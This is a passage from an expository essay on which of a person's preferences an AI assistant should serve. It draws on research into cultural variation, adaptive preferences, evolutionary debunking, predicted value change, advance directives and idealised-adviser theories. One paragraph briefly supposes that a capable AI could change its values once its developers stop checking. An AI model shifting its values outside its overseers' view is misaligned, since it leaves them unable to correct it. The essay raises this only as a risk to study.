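The last column allows for measurement error. If people answer carelessly, or differently from one week to the next, they will seem to differ from others in their country more than they really do. Falk and colleagues consider a very pessimistic assumption, that the correlation between a person's answers on two occasions is 0.33. Dividing the first column by 0.33 gives the last. Such correlations are typically 0.5 to 0.6, so Falk and colleagues are confident that the true share is below half.

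An assistant that knew only Alice's nationality would therefore know little about her preferences. Based on the reported figures, knowing which country she lives in would reduce its typical error in guessing her patience by about 7%. If a designer adjusted an assistant's idea of a good life to each national culture, the assistant would still be wrong about many people, including most of those who disagree with their neighbours.

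Cultures also differ in how much happiness people want. In 2018, Matthew Hornsey and colleagues asked people in many countries how much happiness, health, freedom and other goods they would choose if they could have any amount. People in cultures that emphasise context, change and contradiction, many of them in East Asia, tended to choose more moderate levels for themselves. The same difference did not appear when people described an ideal society, which makes it less likely that they were simply avoiding the ends of rating scales. Kuba Krys and colleagues argued in 2024 that wanting as much happiness as possible is mainly an ideal of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

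If that is right, the same score can mean different things. Suppose Alice rates her happiness at 7 out of 10 and considers 7 ideal, while her neighbour rates his at 8 and wants 10. He is happier, but she is closer to the life she wants. A hedonist would say he is better off and a desire theorist might say she is, so we can't tell from the survey alone who is better off. An assistant that treated every score below 10 as a problem to solve would push Alice towards an ideal she doesn't share.

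The Global Flourishing Study, which published its first main results in 2025, surveys people in many countries with separate questions about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Countries rank differently on these measures. Richer countries tend to do well on financial security but often less well on meaning, and Indonesia scored higher overall than Japan, which is much richer. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much each part counts, and people in Indonesia and Japan might weigh the parts differently. For an assistant, at least, it is safer to report the parts separately, because knowing whether Alice is lonely or short of money is more useful than knowing her average score.

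### Preferences that adjust to restricted options

Even if all preferences have a history, some histories seem worse than others. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The frustration of not getting the grapes changes what the fox wants, without his choosing or noticing it. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive. He contrasted this process with deliberate character planning, as when a Stoic or a Buddhist trains herself to want only what she can have. He thought this training could make a person freer.

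Elster also suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. Someone who moves from the country to the city may come to prefer the city because she has now tried both, in which case she will still prefer it if she has to move back. If she would instead start to prefer the country again, her preferences were only following her circumstances.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that adaptation distorts measures of welfare. People who have been poor or oppressed all their lives may learn to want little and take pleasure in small mercies, because constant longing would be unbearable. If a government measures their welfare by satisfied desires or reported happiness, it will conclude that they need little help. Martha Nussbaum gave the example of Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for most of her life. Men did lighter work for higher pay, but she didn't complain because she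 saw this as the way things were. Nussbaum proposed a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, that governments should secure for everybody. People wouldn't be forced to use them, so Jayamma could keep carrying bricks, but she should have a real opportunity to do something else.

This approach is dangerous because a philosopher who decides that a poor woman's preferences are adaptive can then disregard almost anything the woman says. People with disabilities have a similar complaint. When they say their lives are good, others often assume they have merely lowered their standards. They may have, but they may also have learned something about living with a disability that other people don't know.

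Serene Khader replied to both sides in her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. She denied that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy. A woman who eats last and least in her household may dislike the arrangement but accept it because she would lose her home if she objected. She is bargaining under bad conditions, and it would be insulting and mistaken to treat her as brainwashed. Khader instead identifies adaptive preferences as harmful when they are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that don't support flourishing, and would probably change under better conditions. Outsiders who suspect such a preference should take that as a reason to talk to the person, since they may have misunderstood either the person's situation or what flourishing requires.

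Khader's account still needs an idea of basic flourishing, so it doesn't judge a preference by its origin alone. This seems right. If Alice grew up far from the sea and came to love the mountains, she adapted to restricted options as much as the fox did with the grapes, but nobody thinks she needs help.

Suppose the only shop near Alice with fresh food closed years ago, and she has since come to prefer fast food. An assistant that treated this preference as adaptive and overrode it would be guessing. It could instead find a cheap grocery delivery service, tell her about it, and see what she orders over the next few months. If she still wants burgers, the closed shop is a poor explanation of her preference. Widening her options tests the guess without taking anything away from her, though this works better for preferences shaped by a lack of groceries than for those shaped by a lifetime of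 low pay.

### Evolutionary debunking

Natural selection influences what people want even more generally than poverty or upbringing does. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that use the evolutionary origins of our values to undermine them. It begins with a thought experiment based on one by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief may still happen to be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it either way.

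Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. Their premise is that natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, regardless of what is really good or right. The conclusion drawn is that our values are unjustified, even if some happen to be correct. Global versions of the argument apply to every value in some domain, such as morality, while local versions apply to particular values, such as egoism, the desire for retribution or the belief that human beings matter more than other animals. Dale and Saad emphasise that all these arguments are highly controversial.

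The argument is stronger against beliefs than against tastes. Humans probably crave fat and sugar because calories were scarce for most of our history. If Alice thinks a burger must be good for her because she craves it, this explanation undermines her reasoning, since she would crave it just as much if it were harmful. But if she only says that she likes burgers, she makes no claim for the explanation to undermine. Similarly, the pill in the thought experiment discredits a belief about trees, but a pill that made someone enjoy the sight of baobabs would not make the enjoyment mistaken.

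Dale and Saad argue that even an AI that aims at preferences can't ignore this debate. People may want their values to respond to the best available evidence, which may include facts about evolution. An AI that serves what they want then has to take those facts into account. The facts matter more for extrapolated preferences, because a fully informed Alice would know where her values came from and might give some of them up. In Dale and Saad's example, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose that moral truth consists in what people would accept after full information and reflection, and that people who learned the evolutionary facts would drop this belief. The facts would then count against the belief even though no moral truth exists independently of human attitudes.

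An assistant that extrapolates would need to know which of these arguments to accept. If it accepted all of them, it would discard most of what Alice wants. Her love for her sister has an evolutionary explanation, and her wish to stay alive presumably does too. Dale and Saad worry about this kind of overreach in AI training. A system that learned to reject prejudice against other species because it comes from tribal instincts might also reject people's special concern for friends and family, which may come from the same instincts. They doubt that training a system to ignore debunking arguments would work reliably, because a capable system will probably encounter them anyway and could change its values after its developers have stopped checking. They also think that hiding the arguments could backfire, since the system might infer that its developers had something to hide.

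The most ambitious argument is that evolution has made all our values so deeply mistaken that we cannot even guess at the right ones. If so, no target for AI would be defensible, not even "whatever the true moral theory recommends", because our reasons for choosing that target would also be products of evolution. Dale and Saad consider such global arguments the least plausible. When accepting an argument would mean giving up an enormous number of beliefs, it is often more reasonable to doubt the argument. They also allow that an assistant able to significantly affect only its own user may do nothing wrong by following her preferences, but the problem is more serious for a system that could shape everyone's future.

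### Whether a preference is someone's own

Mitelut and colleagues pointed out that intent always has causes. The same is true of preferences, so having a cause does not by itself disqualify one. If it did, even Alice's wish to have only preferences that are truly her own would not count, since that wish presumably has causes too. To discount one preference and keep another, a critic needs a more specific reason, such as that the preference depends on a false belief or has a cause Alice would object to if she knew about it. Philosophers have developed two main tests for when to discount a preference, one based on the person's present attitude to it and the other on how she acquired it.

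In 1971, Harry Frankfurt proposed a test of a person's present attitude toward their desires. People have desires about their own desires, and he thought this was part of what makes them persons. He imagined two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his addiction and doesn't want to act on his craving, so when he takes the drug, he does so against his own will. The other is happy to be an addict and would renew the craving if it faded. On Frankfurt's account, the second addict's desire is his own in a way that the first addict's is not. He also described a "wanton", who has desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on. Alice is not a wanton, because she set up her refusal rule to stop herself from acting on one of her desires.

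One advantage of the test is that we can apply it by asking the person. It also doesn't require a self free of outside influence, since Alice can make a desire her own by endorsing it, whatever its source. But her endorsement is also an attitude shaped by her history. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still just a desire, and asked why it should have more authority. If it needs approval from a higher desire, that desire needs approval too, and so on without end. Frankfurt later appealed to wholehearted endorsement, which a person gives without reservation and sees no reason to question further. This stops the regress, but thorough enough indoctrination would also produce wholehearted endorsement.

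John Christman therefore made a desire's history part of the test in 1991. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she was aware of it, or would not have resisted had she been aware. She must also have been able to reflect properly, so her lack of resistance doesn't count if hypnosis or terror produced it. Her reasoning must be minimally consistent too. Christman does not require her to have chosen her upbringing. A woman who learns that she loves music because her father sang to her will usually be content with that, so her love of music counts as her own.

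The two tests agree in many cases and differ in some important ones.

| How Alice came to want burgers | Her attitude now | Present endorsement | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents gave her burgers on good days | She is glad she likes them | Her own | Her own, if she is content with how it happened |
| Her parents gave her burgers on good days | She wishes the craving would go away | Not her own | Possibly her own, since she may not object to how it happened |
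| Advertisers exploited her loneliness as a child | She is glad she likes them and knows nothing of this | Her own | Not her own, if she would have resisted had she noticed |
| The shop with fresh food closed | She is glad she likes them | Her own | Depends on whether she would have resisted the change |

The case in the third row gives the best argument for looking at the history of a person's values. Alfred Mele strengthened it with a case in which brainwashers secretly give one professor the values of a harder-working colleague. Afterwards the two women want and endorse the same things, but only one developed her values herself. It is hard to believe that this makes no difference. But if the brainwashed professor learns what happened, thinks it over for years and decides to keep her new values, it becomes harder to insist that they aren't hers.

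The history test is also much harder to apply. Nobody knows exactly how most of their preferences formed, and Alice can only guess what she would have resisted at the age of six. Her judgement today also comes from the upbringing she is supposed to judge. Someone who grew up in a community that discourages doubt may find nothing to object to in how it raised her. Christman would answer that such a community may have damaged her ability to reflect, but to check for such damage, an assistant would have to judge whole cultures that it usually knows very little about.

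For everyday decisions, an assistant should probably start with what Alice now endorses wanting, because she can report it and correct any misunderstanding. The history of a desire becomes relevant when there is a specific reason to suspect it has a cause she would reject. If the assistant learned about the advertisers, it could tell her and let her decide whether it matters. She might get angry and stop wanting burgers, or she might not care and order one. Either reaction would be better evidence of what she wants than a theory of how advertising affects children.

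Neither test removes the conflict between Alice's refusal rule and tonight's message. She disowned the craving when she made the rule, but she may wholeheartedly endorse it tonight. Her childhood is the same in both cases, so learning more about it will not tell the assistant which judgment to follow.

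## Which of a person's past, present and future preferences should count

Alice made her refusal rule in January and wants to break it in March. Adults usually change more than they expect, so she may not have allowed for her later preferences when she made the rule. That is why it can matter which of her preferences an assistant follows.

### How well people foresee their own changes

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme. Some participants reported how they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so that both groups were describing the same decade of life. In the study closest to Alice's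 case, 7,130 people named their favourite kind of music, food, holiday and hobby, and their best friend, and said either whether each had been different ten years ago or whether it would be different in ten years' time. People expected fewer changes than people ten years older remembered. The same was true of personality and basic values such as security and success.

People can overpay when they misjudge their future preferences. In an experiment with 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform that week. The payments were hypothetical, though, and part of the gap may come from bands getting worse rather than fans' tastes changing.

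One weakness critics soon pointed out was that the study relied on memory. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, wrote that data on actual change would have made it more convincing. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this by comparing their results with an American survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the survey's two sets of scores agreed at 0.52. The changes people remembered in the study implied 0.51 and the changes they predicted implied 0.65, which suggests that the forecasts were wrong rather than the memories. The comparison is rough, though, because the two groups answered different questionnaires.

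The other criticism is statistical. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, whose objection the science writer David Berreby explains, noted that someone can expect to change without being able to say how. Suppose each of Alice's five favourites has a 30% chance of changing within ten years. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so she will predict no changes at all. On average, 1.5 of them will change, and there is an 83% chance that at least one will. Her predictions are as good as they can be, but the study would still count her as having an illusion. One follow-up study avoids this problem because it asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person". They too expected less change than older people remembered.

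A later paper, *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017), surveyed 155 American students twice, a year apart, and 203 students before and after they graduated. On most measures of personality, values and general knowledge, the students changed more than they had predicted. The students in this study also remembered less change than they had undergone.

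The students were worst at predicting declines. In the year-long study, students whose personality scores fell had predicted an average rise of about 4 points on a 100-point scale, but dropped by 12. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of 8 points and gained 13. Some of this is measurement error, since a student who filled in the second survey on a bad day would seem to have declined in a way nobody could have predicted. But if the pattern is real, it matters for rules like Alice's, because people make such rules to guard against changes they would regard as a decline.

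Researchers disagree about whether people also underestimate changes in life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three surveys of 2,390 American adults, taken about nine years apart. Average satisfaction stayed close to 7.9 out of 10. When they compared each person's expected change with the actual change, 38% were accurate, 36% expected too little change and 26% expected too much. They concluded that most people did not underestimate change.

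Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed data from the same surveys and concluded the opposite. They argued that a population's average satisfaction can stay much the same while each person's rises and falls. Individuals' satisfaction changed by more than they had predicted, but only by about 0.15 points on average. Ellenberg's objection also applies to this result, because a person who thinks she is as likely to become happier as less happy will sensibly predict no change.

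Many people also have mistaken beliefs about which traits change. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. They rated personality traits among the most stable. But in long-running surveys of about 167,000 people in four countries, average scores on personality traits changed about as much as those for self-esteem or life satisfaction, and sometimes more. Average extraversion, for example, was about 0.8 standard deviations lower at 90 than at 15.

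An assistant doesn't need to know whether people's forecasts are irrational. Even if Alice forecast as well as anyone could, a ten-year rule would probably still apply to her after she had changed in ways she did not predict.

### How stable treatment choices are

Medicine has a close equivalent of Alice's rule. In an advance directive, a person states which treatments she would want if she became too ill to decide. This works best if her choices stay the same as her illness progresses.

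Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. The studies asked patients at least twice about their aims, such as living longer or being comfortable, about treatments such as resuscitation, or about where they wanted to die. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their answer at some point. According to *Same, same, but different?*, a study of older adults living at home, an earlier comprehensive review found that such preferences were generally stable, although studies varied widely.

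The different results come partly from how often researchers asked. Murali and colleagues note that the earlier reviews relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. Among the better studies in their own review, each additional round of questions was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed their answers. Some of this rise is inevitable, because a patient counted as unstable if she changed her answer even once, and more rounds gave her more chances to do so. Murali and colleagues also used the highest figure when a study reported several, which overstates instability, but a few studies counted patients who dropped out as stable, which has the opposite effect.

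Patients changed their minds for different reasons. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to switch to wanting aggressive treatment. In another, those who felt hopeless tended to shift from wanting to prolong life to wanting to improve its quality. A patient who refuses chemotherapy after learning that her cancer is incurable may have the same values as before. This is less clear if she refuses because she has become depressed. A form that records only her choice would look the same in both cases.

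Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to make decisions when the time comes, instead of relying on documents. That is good advice while a patient can still decide, but it doesn't help once they no longer can, which is the situation the documents are meant for.

### Change and noise over two weeks

People give different answers to the same question even over a few days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed characteristics, including number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past drinking and years of life they could gain. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled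 so that people wouldn't recognise them. The researchers analysed responses from the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

On average, between 6% and 20% of a person's answers to a repeated pair differed from their usual answer. Answering by coin toss would give a figure of only about 34% to 38%, so 20% is a lot of inconsistency. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient and less consistent when the facts were more evenly balanced. Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, because people who took longer to answer were, if anything, slightly less consistent.

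This instability makes it harder to predict what someone will choose. Keswani and colleagues trained models on part of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. A language model trained on everyone's answers together did worse overall, and its error rate was 5 points higher for the least stable group. When they trained a model on a single session, its predictions for this group usually got worse as more questions went by.

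Random noise would make predictions worse but wouldn't make them deteriorate over time, so the last result suggests that some people changed how they decided. The change may not have been an improvement. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer facts in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or because they had got tired of reading about eight facts per patient. An AI should follow the later answers in the first case and perhaps the earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues think that choices alone can't show which it was, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

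### Learning and real changes of value

Changing preferences were one of the reasons Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave for aligning an assistant with the norms of its role instead. How serious the problem is depends on the kind of change. Sometimes a person learns how to get what she already wanted, and sometimes she comes to want something different. A simple formula shows the difference. Suppose Alice scores a burger as

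value = e − p · h

where e is how much she would enjoy it, p is the chance that it harms her health, and h is how much she minds the harm. Not ordering scores zero. If e is 3, h is 10 and Alice thinks p is 0.5, the burger scores −2 and she refuses it. If a blood test then shows that p is only 0.1, the score rises to 2 and she orders it. Her values have not changed, and the January Alice would have ordered it too if she had seen the test.

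Now suppose that both Alices know that p is 0.1, but h was 40 in January and is 10 in March. The burger scores −1 for the January Alice and 2 for the March Alice. They agree about every medical fact but disagree about whether to eat the burger. Another blood test won't settle the disagreement, because no test measures what h ought to be.

Values can change through drift, choice or transformation. In drift, nobody decides on the change and the person may not notice it, as when someone who loved parties at twenty finds at fifty that she would rather stay at home. People can also choose to change what they value. The philosopher Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), describes students who take a music class hoping to come to love music they can't yet fully appreciate. A transformation happens when a single experience, such as having a child or fighting in a war, changes a person's priorities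 in ways she could not have imagined.

Better information alone can't settle any of these cases. A twenty-year-old might learn for certain that she will prefer quiet evenings at fifty, but that doesn't give her a reason to miss tonight's party. An extrapolation that only adds facts therefore depends heavily on the moment in her life it starts from, and to choose that moment we need a view about which of her preferences should count.

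### Past desires and binding promises

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discussed the authority of past desires using the example of a man who, when he was young, wanted above all to be a poet. His desire did not depend on his still wanting this later. Now he is older and has no interest in writing poetry. Most people would say that his old ambition gives him no reason to start, however strong it was and however long it lasted. Richard Brandt gave a similar example of a man who, at six, wanted to celebrate his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster, but no longer likes the idea when the day comes.

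But this is awkward for anyone who thinks future desires count. We expect a young woman to save for her retirement even if she doesn't care about being old, because she will care later. If desires can count at times when she doesn't have them, we need to explain why only future ones do. One answer is that a person who has lost a desire no longer benefits from fulfilling it. This explains the roller coaster well, but it is less convincing for desires that were never about her own benefit, such as a wish to keep a promise to a friend who has died.

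In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

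Suppose he does change his mind in middle age and asks her to release him from the gift. She may feel that she can't, because she made her promise to the young man, and only he could release her from it. Parfit thought this reaction made sense. In his view, what matters in a person's survival is how much of their memory, character and intentions continues. A man with few of his youthful ideals left may be so weakly connected to his younger self that treating them as two people is only a slight exaggeration.

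The case is persuasive partly because of details that have little to do with time. The gift would help people much poorer than the nobleman, so we may side with the young man because he is right. If he had been a miser in his youth and made his wife promise never to let him give anything away, few of us would want her to keep her word. The promise itself also matters, since it can bind his wife even if the young man's wishes have no authority over his later life.

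### Experiences that change the standard

L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), considers choices that change the person who will later judge the result. She imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say that they love it, that they would never go back, and that you can't understand what it is like until you try. But becoming vampires may have changed what they value, and if so, their happiness doesn't show that becoming one would be good by your current standards.

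Paul thinks that many real decisions are like this, and her main example is having a first child. A woman who has never been a parent can't know what it will be like for her, so she can't work out how much she would value it. The experience may also change what she cares about most. If she now values her independence above everything else but would value her child more after the birth, she might be happy afterwards with either choice. Asking which one she would be happy with therefore doesn't help.

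Paul accepts that a prospective parent can use other parents' accounts, or surveys of people like her, to predict how satisfied she will be, but denies that such evidence lets her make the decision from her own point of view. Paul suggests deciding based on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one would become. This is an attractive way to think about parenthood. It is harder to apply to experiences that might damage the person, such as taking heroin, because curiosity alone is a poor reason to try them.

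### Weighing the selves together

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats the problem as one of combining values. Each of a person's past, present and future selves scores an option by its own standards. The person multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total:

V(a) = w₁ · u_past(a) + w₂ · u_present(a) + w₃ · u_future(a)

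Here a is an option, each u is one self's score for it, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose the three Alices score the options as follows.

| | Keep the rule | Drop the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alice in January | 9 | 2 |
| Alice tonight | 4 | 7 |
| Alice next year | 6 | 5 |

If January's Alice, tonight's Alice and next year's Alice count equally, keeping the rule scores 6.3 and dropping it scores 4.7, so she should keep it. If tonight's Alice gets 70% of the weight, next year's 20% and January's 10%, keeping it scores 4.9 and dropping it scores 6.1, so she should drop it. When the past and future Alices share the remaining weight equally, dropping the rule scores higher once tonight's Alice has more than four-sevenths (about 57%) of the total. People who agree on all six scores can therefore still disagree about what Alice should do, because they may weight the three Alices differently.

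The weights might depend on how closely each self is connected to the present one, in line with Parfit's view of survival. This would give last week's Alice more influence than six-year-old Alice. But connection is hard to measure to within a few percentage points, and in this example an error of that size could change the result.

The scores raise two further problems. First, they have to be on the same scale. If the January Alice was simply more emphatic than the others, her 9 and 2 may not express a stronger preference than tonight's 4 and 7. Second, the future Alice may depend on the choice. If she keeps to her diet, next year's Alice may be proud of it and give that choice an 8, but if she drops it, next year's Alice may have stopped caring and give that choice an 8 too. Her future preferences then favour neither option, and the problem is worse if the assistant helps decide which future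 Alice will exist.

### Earlier wishes and contented dementia

The hardest cases are those in which a person can no longer understand the reasons for their earlier preferences. Ronald Dworkin discusses one in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student had written about Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed painting much the same picture again and again, turned the pages of mystery novels without following them, and seemed to be one of the happiest people he had ever met. Dworkin asks us to suppose that, before she became ill, Margo had signed a document asking doctors not to treat any other life-threatening disease she got once she had dementia, and that she then catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure.

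Dworkin argues that doctors should respect the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying music or being free of pain, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life as a whole is good by one's own standards. Treatment would serve the experiential interests Margo still has. But her critical interests include how her life ends, and only the earlier Margo could judge that. Respecting autonomy means letting people shape their lives according to their own values, so Dworkin thinks her earlier decision stays in force after she loses the capacity to make a new one.

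Rebecca Dresser disagreed in 1995, arguing that healthy people often know little about what living with dementia is like, and that someone who signs such a document can't reconsider it once she finds out. Many people also take life as it comes and don't have the settled view of their life as a whole that Dworkin describes. Above all, Margo now enjoys her days and has no wish to die. Dresser thinks doctors should mainly consider the patient's present interests, and that a policy of letting happy patients die for the sake of values they no longer hold would be wrong.

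The evidence on forecasting supports part of Dresser's case. Seriously ill patients often revise their choices as their health changes, so a healthy person's prediction about life with dementia is probably unreliable. But if Margo had nursed her mother through dementia for ten years, she would have known the disease well and might still have thought that such an ending would spoil her life. She would then disagree with her later self about values, and more information would not resolve the disagreement.

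Agnieszka Jaworska proposed an intermediate view in 1999. She argued that many people in the earlier stages of Alzheimer's can still value things, which means thinking them worthwhile and not just wanting them, even if they can no longer plan how to pursue them. She concluded that carers should help these people live by the values they still have. On this view, Margo's document would become relevant only when she could no longer value anything, and Dworkin and Dresser would still disagree about what to do then.

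### What the assistant should do about Alice's rule

Unlike Margo, Alice can still understand her own rule and the reasons for it. Dworkin argues that earlier decisions have authority only when the person can no longer make new ones, so he, like Dresser, would let Alice cancel. They might hesitate if her craving were so strong that she couldn't really think about the decision. Some people with bipolar disorder write "Ulysses contracts" for this reason, asking doctors to treat them during a future episode of mania even if they refuse at the time. An ordinary craving for a burger impairs judgment much less than mania does.

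Parfit's example of the poet suggests that the rule has no force if Alice has really stopped caring about her diet. His example of the nobleman suggests that it might have some force if she had told the assistant that health was essential to who she was and that it should never listen to her if she changed her mind. But the case for refusing Alice would still be weaker than the wife's case for refusing the nobleman, because nobody else's livelihood depends on what Alice eats and she is hardly a different person after two months.

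Paul's argument would apply if Alice were considering something that might change her more deeply, such as moving to a farm and growing all her own food. The assistant could tell her what other people say about it, but it shouldn't recommend the move just because she would be glad afterwards, since she might be just as glad if she stayed. It could ask whether she wants to find out what that life is like, and suggest trying it for a month first.

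To use Pettigrew's method, the assistant would need weights, and Alice is the obvious person to ask. When she makes the rule, it could ask what should happen if she changes her mind after a day, a month or a year. Her answers would show roughly how much authority she wants to give her later selves. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because Alice might answer differently tonight, but it at least stops the assistant from choosing the weights for her.

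None of these views requires the assistant to treat a single message as a change of mind. If a fifth of a person's answers to a hard question are out of character, two independent answers will both be out of character only 4% of the time. Two messages Alice sends while hungry on the same evening are not independent, so the assistant should ask again after breakfast, which fits a rule that lapses a day after she cancels it. Tonight it could wait half an hour before ordering, which would give Alice some of the protection she wanted in January without inconveniencing her much in March. It could also ask every few months whether an old rule still stands, because when Alice made the rule she probably underestimated how much she would change.

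A longer delay, or even a refusal, would be reasonable if she had asked for one and her later choice, such as gambling away her savings, could do serious and permanent harm.

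## Whether reflection leads a person to one answer

Waiting until after breakfast gives Alice a few hours to think, but supporters of extrapolation want to know what she would conclude after thinking for much longer and with far more information. They need that question to have a definite answer. If a fully informed Alice might either endorse or reject her diet depending on what she happened to read first, she has no definite reflective preference for an assistant to estimate.

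### Comparing lives from the inside

Full-information theories, such as Railton's, hold that a person's good is what she would want if she knew everything relevant, including what each life open to her would be like. Rosati (1995) treats Brandt's theory as closely related. In the 1990s several philosophers argued that nobody could have the knowledge these theories require, even with enough time and intelligence. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable.

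Sobel's argument rests on two claims, which crazy88 and a co-author set out in their post on ideal advisers. The first is that some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them. The second is that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. In Sobel's example, someone who has already kissed many people can't find out what a particular kiss would have been like as her first.

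The same applies to Alice if she could become either a restaurant critic or a farmer in a remote valley. On the farm, the first strawberries of June would delight her, partly because she would have eaten nothing so good for months. An adviser who had already lived the critic's life would find the strawberries pleasant and the winters dull. An adviser who began with the farm might find the restaurants wasteful. Neither adviser would know both lives the way Alice would if she were living them.

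Sobel thought the most plausible remedy was amnesia. The adviser would live one life, forget it, live the next, and get all her memories back at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is different from living it, especially when she remembers thousands of other lives with different standards at the same time. With her memories back, the adviser would judge the strawberries from a point of view no farmer ever had. The process might also drive her insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but then she might be too unlike Alice to speak for her.

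Even if a fully informed version of Alice could manage all this, her outlook would still change over time. The informed Alice of January and the informed Alice of March may give conflicting advice, so full information doesn't settle how to weigh a person's earlier and later selves.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls that Rosati, David Velleman and Don Loeb shared the central doubt that anyone could have an accurate forecast of every life a person might lead. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's deeper explanation that the limitations these theories remove do much to shape how we value things. Dinner with a friend may matter to Alice because she is hungry, has only one free evening this week and doesn't know how the conversation will go. An adviser without those limitations might struggle to see why it mattered.

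### How defenders reply

Some defenders deny that a person has to live a life to judge it. We don't need to try both to know that a day spent with a good book is better than a day of being attacked by baboons. This is convincing when lives differ that much, but it doesn't help us compare the critic's life with the farmer's. But an assistant rarely has to compare whole lives. Alice, for example, has eaten plenty of burgers and salads, and neither has made her unable to appreciate the other.

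Others accept that some comparisons have no answer, even though others clearly do. Similarly, no exact number of hairs makes a man bald, but some men clearly are. If some informed versions of Alice would recommend the farm and others the restaurants, perhaps neither life is better for her, but all of them would still warn her against a life with scurvy. An assistant could act where these versions agree and leave the other choices to Alice. The usefulness of this approach depends on how often they agree, and nobody knows how often that is.

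In 2009 Sobel himself still considered informed desires the most plausible account of well-being, and he defended them against an objection that David Enoch had made in 2005. Enoch compared idealising a person's desires to changing the battery in a watch. We change the battery because there is a correct time, and a watch with a good battery is more likely to show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to change the battery. Similarly, if Alice's desires are what make things good for her, it is unclear why anyone should correct them.

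Sobel answers that information makes a desire accurate about what is desired. People who want to find their favourite ice cream can rinse their mouths between flavours and vary the tasting order without any view about which flavour they ought to prefer. If Alice wants a burger because she imagines it will taste as it did when she was six, then in a sense she doesn't want the burger she would actually get.

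This is a good reason to correct her picture of the burger, but not to make her calmer or more consistent, or to decide which of her conflicting desires should win. Sobel also accepts that the less accurate an idealisation's forecast is, the weaker this justification becomes. His defence is therefore strongest for small, familiar choices, where his own 1994 objection hardly applies.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that in Railton's version of the theory, the informed self can't reasonably want the actual person to want something unless that person has a rational way of coming to want it. Her recommendations therefore depend on what she could reliably explain. An adviser who had lived a thousand lives might have learned a great deal that she could never explain to Alice, and on this view she couldn't reasonably base her recommendations on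 it.

### A parliament of possible selves

crazy88 and a co-author suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of Alice, starting from different times in her life and developing in different ways. Some of them would then vote on what the actual Alice should do, and trade votes with one another. No member would have to live every life, so nobody would need amnesia, and the vote would combine their conflicting advice.

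They acknowledge that no member could compare her own life with all the others, so members might overrate or underrate parts of it. They also acknowledge that if most of the possible lives would drive Alice mad, choosing members at random could fill the parliament with mad members, and that accurate simulations might be people with moral claims of their own.

The parliament also needs a voting rule. Imagine nine simulated Alices with the following views on diet.

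| Number of Alices | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Strict diet | Weekly burger | No rule |
| 3 | No rule | Weekly burger | Strict diet |
| 2 | Weekly burger | No rule | Strict diet |

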